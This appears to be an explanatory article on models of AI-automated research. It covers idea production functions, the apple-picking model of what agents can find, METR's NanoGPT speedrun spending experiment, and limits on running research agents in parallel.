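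In the main simulation, firms combine the most distant ideas when AI does about 80 per cent of research tasks. Beyond that point, they combine closer ideas, but knowledge grows ever faster because innovations become more frequent. Growth eventually slows only in an alternative simulation, in which distant discoveries create more opportunities for competitors and additional firms get in each other's way less. In that simulation, the distance between combined ideas peaks at about 25 per cent automation and growth peaks at about 70 per cent. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the parameter values for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

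In the model, each innovation multiplies knowledge by a factor that doesn't depend on the existing stock, and a larger stock doesn't make innovations rarer, so φ is 1 at every level of automation. The slowdown happens because automation changes the size of innovations and the number of firms doing research, and so firms add less knowledge at a given stock. Since this result depends on firms' incentives, it may not apply to a company that directs all its AI researchers itself.

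The evidence on what scientists do with AI is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 per cent. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, but the narrowing suggests more duplication, which would lower λ. Another study they cite found an opposite shift after the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown.

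### The common-effort assumption

If φ differs between AI and human researchers, historical data may be a poor guide to r after automation. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and computation for experiments into a single measure of research effort. They acknowledge that this assumes all three interact with existing knowledge in the same way. This assumption lets them use data on human research to predict what AI will do.

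To see what depends on it, let people and AI have separate terms in the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ_H·A^(φ_H)·H^(λ_H) + θ_M·A^(φ_M)·M^(λ_M)

Here H is human effort and M is AI effort. For most of the history of AI research, M was close to zero, so we can use past data to estimate only the first term. After full automation, only the second term remains, and r becomes λ_M/(1 − φ_M).

Suppose the data show that λ_H is 0.8 and φ_H is 0, and suppose λ_M is also 0.8. Then r stays at 0.8 if φ_M is 0, rises to 1.14 if φ_M is 0.3, and falls to 0.62 if φ_M is −0.3. The historical record would be the same in all three cases.

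The assumption can hold even if an AI researcher is not as good as a person. If an hour of AI work is always worth ten minutes of human work, one can convert AI hours into human hours. The conversion fails if the rate changes as knowledge accumulates. For example, if AI can solve only certain kinds of problems, its work may be worth a lot until it has solved them and very little afterwards.

The assumption is a sensible starting point. People and AI systems work on the same algorithms and run experiments on the same chips, and ideas are hard to find partly because of the problems themselves. If an algorithm has no easy improvements left, AI won't find one either. On this view, AI might search faster, but fishing-out would affect it as much as it affects people.

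However, how easy an idea is to find also depends on who is looking. Automated researchers may find many improvements that people overlooked because the work was tedious or outside their specialism. Progress would be fast at first, then slow down once AI had used up this backlog. An economist who measured only the early phase would expect too much from automation.

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition for acceleration that avoids the common-effort assumption, but using it would require measuring its elasticities in research that AI actually does.

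### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, work out what happens if AI agents can find only some of the remaining improvements. They compare research to picking apples with the help of a cheap robot that reaches only the lower branches. Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A the spending on people and agents, and s_H and s_A the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. Then

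share of apples left = h·e^(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−s_H·x_H)

The first term represents the fruit on the lower branches, which people and agents can both pick, and the second represents the fruit that only people can reach. The table assumes that h is 0.4 and that agents find fruit ten times as fast as people for the same money (s_A = 1 and s_H = 0.1).

| Spending | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
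|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 5 | 39% | 40% |
| 10 | 63% | 40% |
| 20 | 86% | 40% |

Agents are well ahead at first, but people catch up when each side has spent about 5, and agents never get beyond 40 per cent. A company that used both would spend the first 1.8 on agents and the rest on people. Each improved generation of agents would therefore cause a jump in progress, after which people would make progress at the same proportional rate as before.

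In the idea production function, A is a single number, so it makes no difference who made the earlier discoveries. It does matter in the apple-picking model, where earlier human work leaves the agents' performance relative to people unchanged, but earlier work by agents reduces it. Running an agent twice does not give twice the benefit. If agents continue alone, their φ falls without limit as they approach the top of their reach.

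The model leaves out the standing-on-shoulders effect, because picking one apple never makes another grow. Cunningham and Shetty note that human discoveries create further opportunities for agents. They also mention that the model leaves out the help AI gives people in doing research. The model is best suited to a set of separate improvements to an existing algorithm.

Acceleration is still possible in a second version of the model, in which picking apples makes the next robot taller. It depends on how many apples hang just above the present robot's reach. If each apple picked brings more than one new apple within reach, every generation of robots picks more than the last. For example, if each apple brings 1.2 others within reach, a first harvest of 10 leads to harvests of 12, 14.4 and so on. If each brings only 0.8, the harvests shrink to 8, then 6.4, and the total never exceeds 50. Because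 the number of apples can vary with height, agents' progress might accelerate for several generations and then stall, or stall first and then accelerate.

### What agents achieve with more money

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can currently do most tasks either more cheaply than people or not at all. More spending on agents therefore solves many problems cheaply and then stops helping.

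METR (2026) tested this pattern on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and started them from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. It then calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the amount people would have needed to spend to achieve the same improvement.

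To work out how much human labour the records took, METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the hours behind each one. METR settled on about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 per cent improvement.

The apparent gains from two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 per cent of these gains, and described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs".

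For the better models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same speed-up, so the last $5,000 brought about as much as the second $1,000. The gain from a further dollar therefore roughly halved each time spending doubled. Ordinary fishing-out cannot explain such a steep decline, because the stock of knowledge grew by at most 1.5 per cent over the whole run. For that growth to cause even one halving, β would have to be above 46, far beyond any estimate for a real field. A limit on what the agents could find, as in the apple-picking model, is a much better explanation. So is repetition, since GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants that mostly rearranged a few settings.

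By contrast, when people in the same contest cut training time from three minutes to one and a half, the labour they needed for each 1 per cent improvement hardly changed. METR infers a β of about 0, which makes φ about 1 if λ is 1. The contributors said their tools and intuition improved, but the remaining ideas became harder to find. METR doubts that these effects would stay balanced over a wider range. The estimate covers only one doubling of training speed, relies on guesses about working hours and leaves out the effort behind published papers that inspired some of the records.

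If both findings are right, existing knowledge affected people and agents differently, which counts against the common-effort assumption. But the comparison is unequal. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, while the human figure excludes computation. The human record also combines the work of 38 people over two years, whereas each agent run used one model for up to five days. A fairer test would let many different models build on each other's results.

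The horizon also depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. For Opus 4.8, it would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people could achieve a 1 per cent improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. The difference between older and newer models is more informative, because it suggests that agents' horizons grow with each generation. Cunningham and Shetty had loosely estimated the value of agents' work on such problems in March 2026 at between a week and a month of professional effort.

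Some of the waste may be easy to fix. R&D World, a trade publication, describes a trial of two AI research agents that could check their remaining budget at any time. One stopped seven hours before its deadline, although its own reviewer had just rejected the work. The other spent its full $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused. Better planning would get more from the same budget, but it would not necessarily change how much agents benefit from past knowledge.

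### Limits to working in parallel

A company with millions of AI researchers would need to find useful work for all of them at once. The idea production function implies that it always can, because doubling R multiplies new knowledge by 2^λ however large R already is. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, carry out and test improvements one after another.

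He therefore limits effective research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the technology for dividing and combining their work. Software that coordinates a team of agents is one example of such technology. In the notation used here,

effective R = min(R, P)

where P is the largest amount of effort that researchers can usefully apply at once. A simple version of the idea is to suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises P by π per cent. When P is the limit, φ must exceed 1 − πλ for progress to accelerate. The table assumes that λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.3, so r is 1.14 without the limit.

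| π | Growth rate after software doubles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | × 1.07 | The limit does not matter |
| 0.9 | × 1.01 | Much slower acceleration |
| 0.875 | × 1 | Constant growth |
| 0.5 | × 0.81 | Slowdown |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. In his model, past data are more useful for ruling out an explosion than for predicting one. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, AI will not cause an explosion on fixed inputs. If they have improved faster, whether AI causes one still depends on how quickly P rises.

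New copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without a training period, so Trammell thinks automation could cause a large one-time rise in P. But copies of the same model tend to have the same biases, so they may pursue the same ideas. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Even a perfectly coordinated team would have to wait for experiments, because each step of a training run depends on the one before. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires faster chips.

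None of this changes φ, but an economist who assumes a constant λ would mistake the agents' duplicated work for fishing-out.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. The results would show how much λ falls as the group grows. To estimate φ for AI, researchers would instead keep the agents and their budget the same and start some groups with much more accumulated knowledge than others. METR tried starting agents from an older NanoGPT record, which had a training time of about five minutes, but found signs that the agents' training data had included later solutions, so a valid test needs a project whose later discoveries are not in that data.
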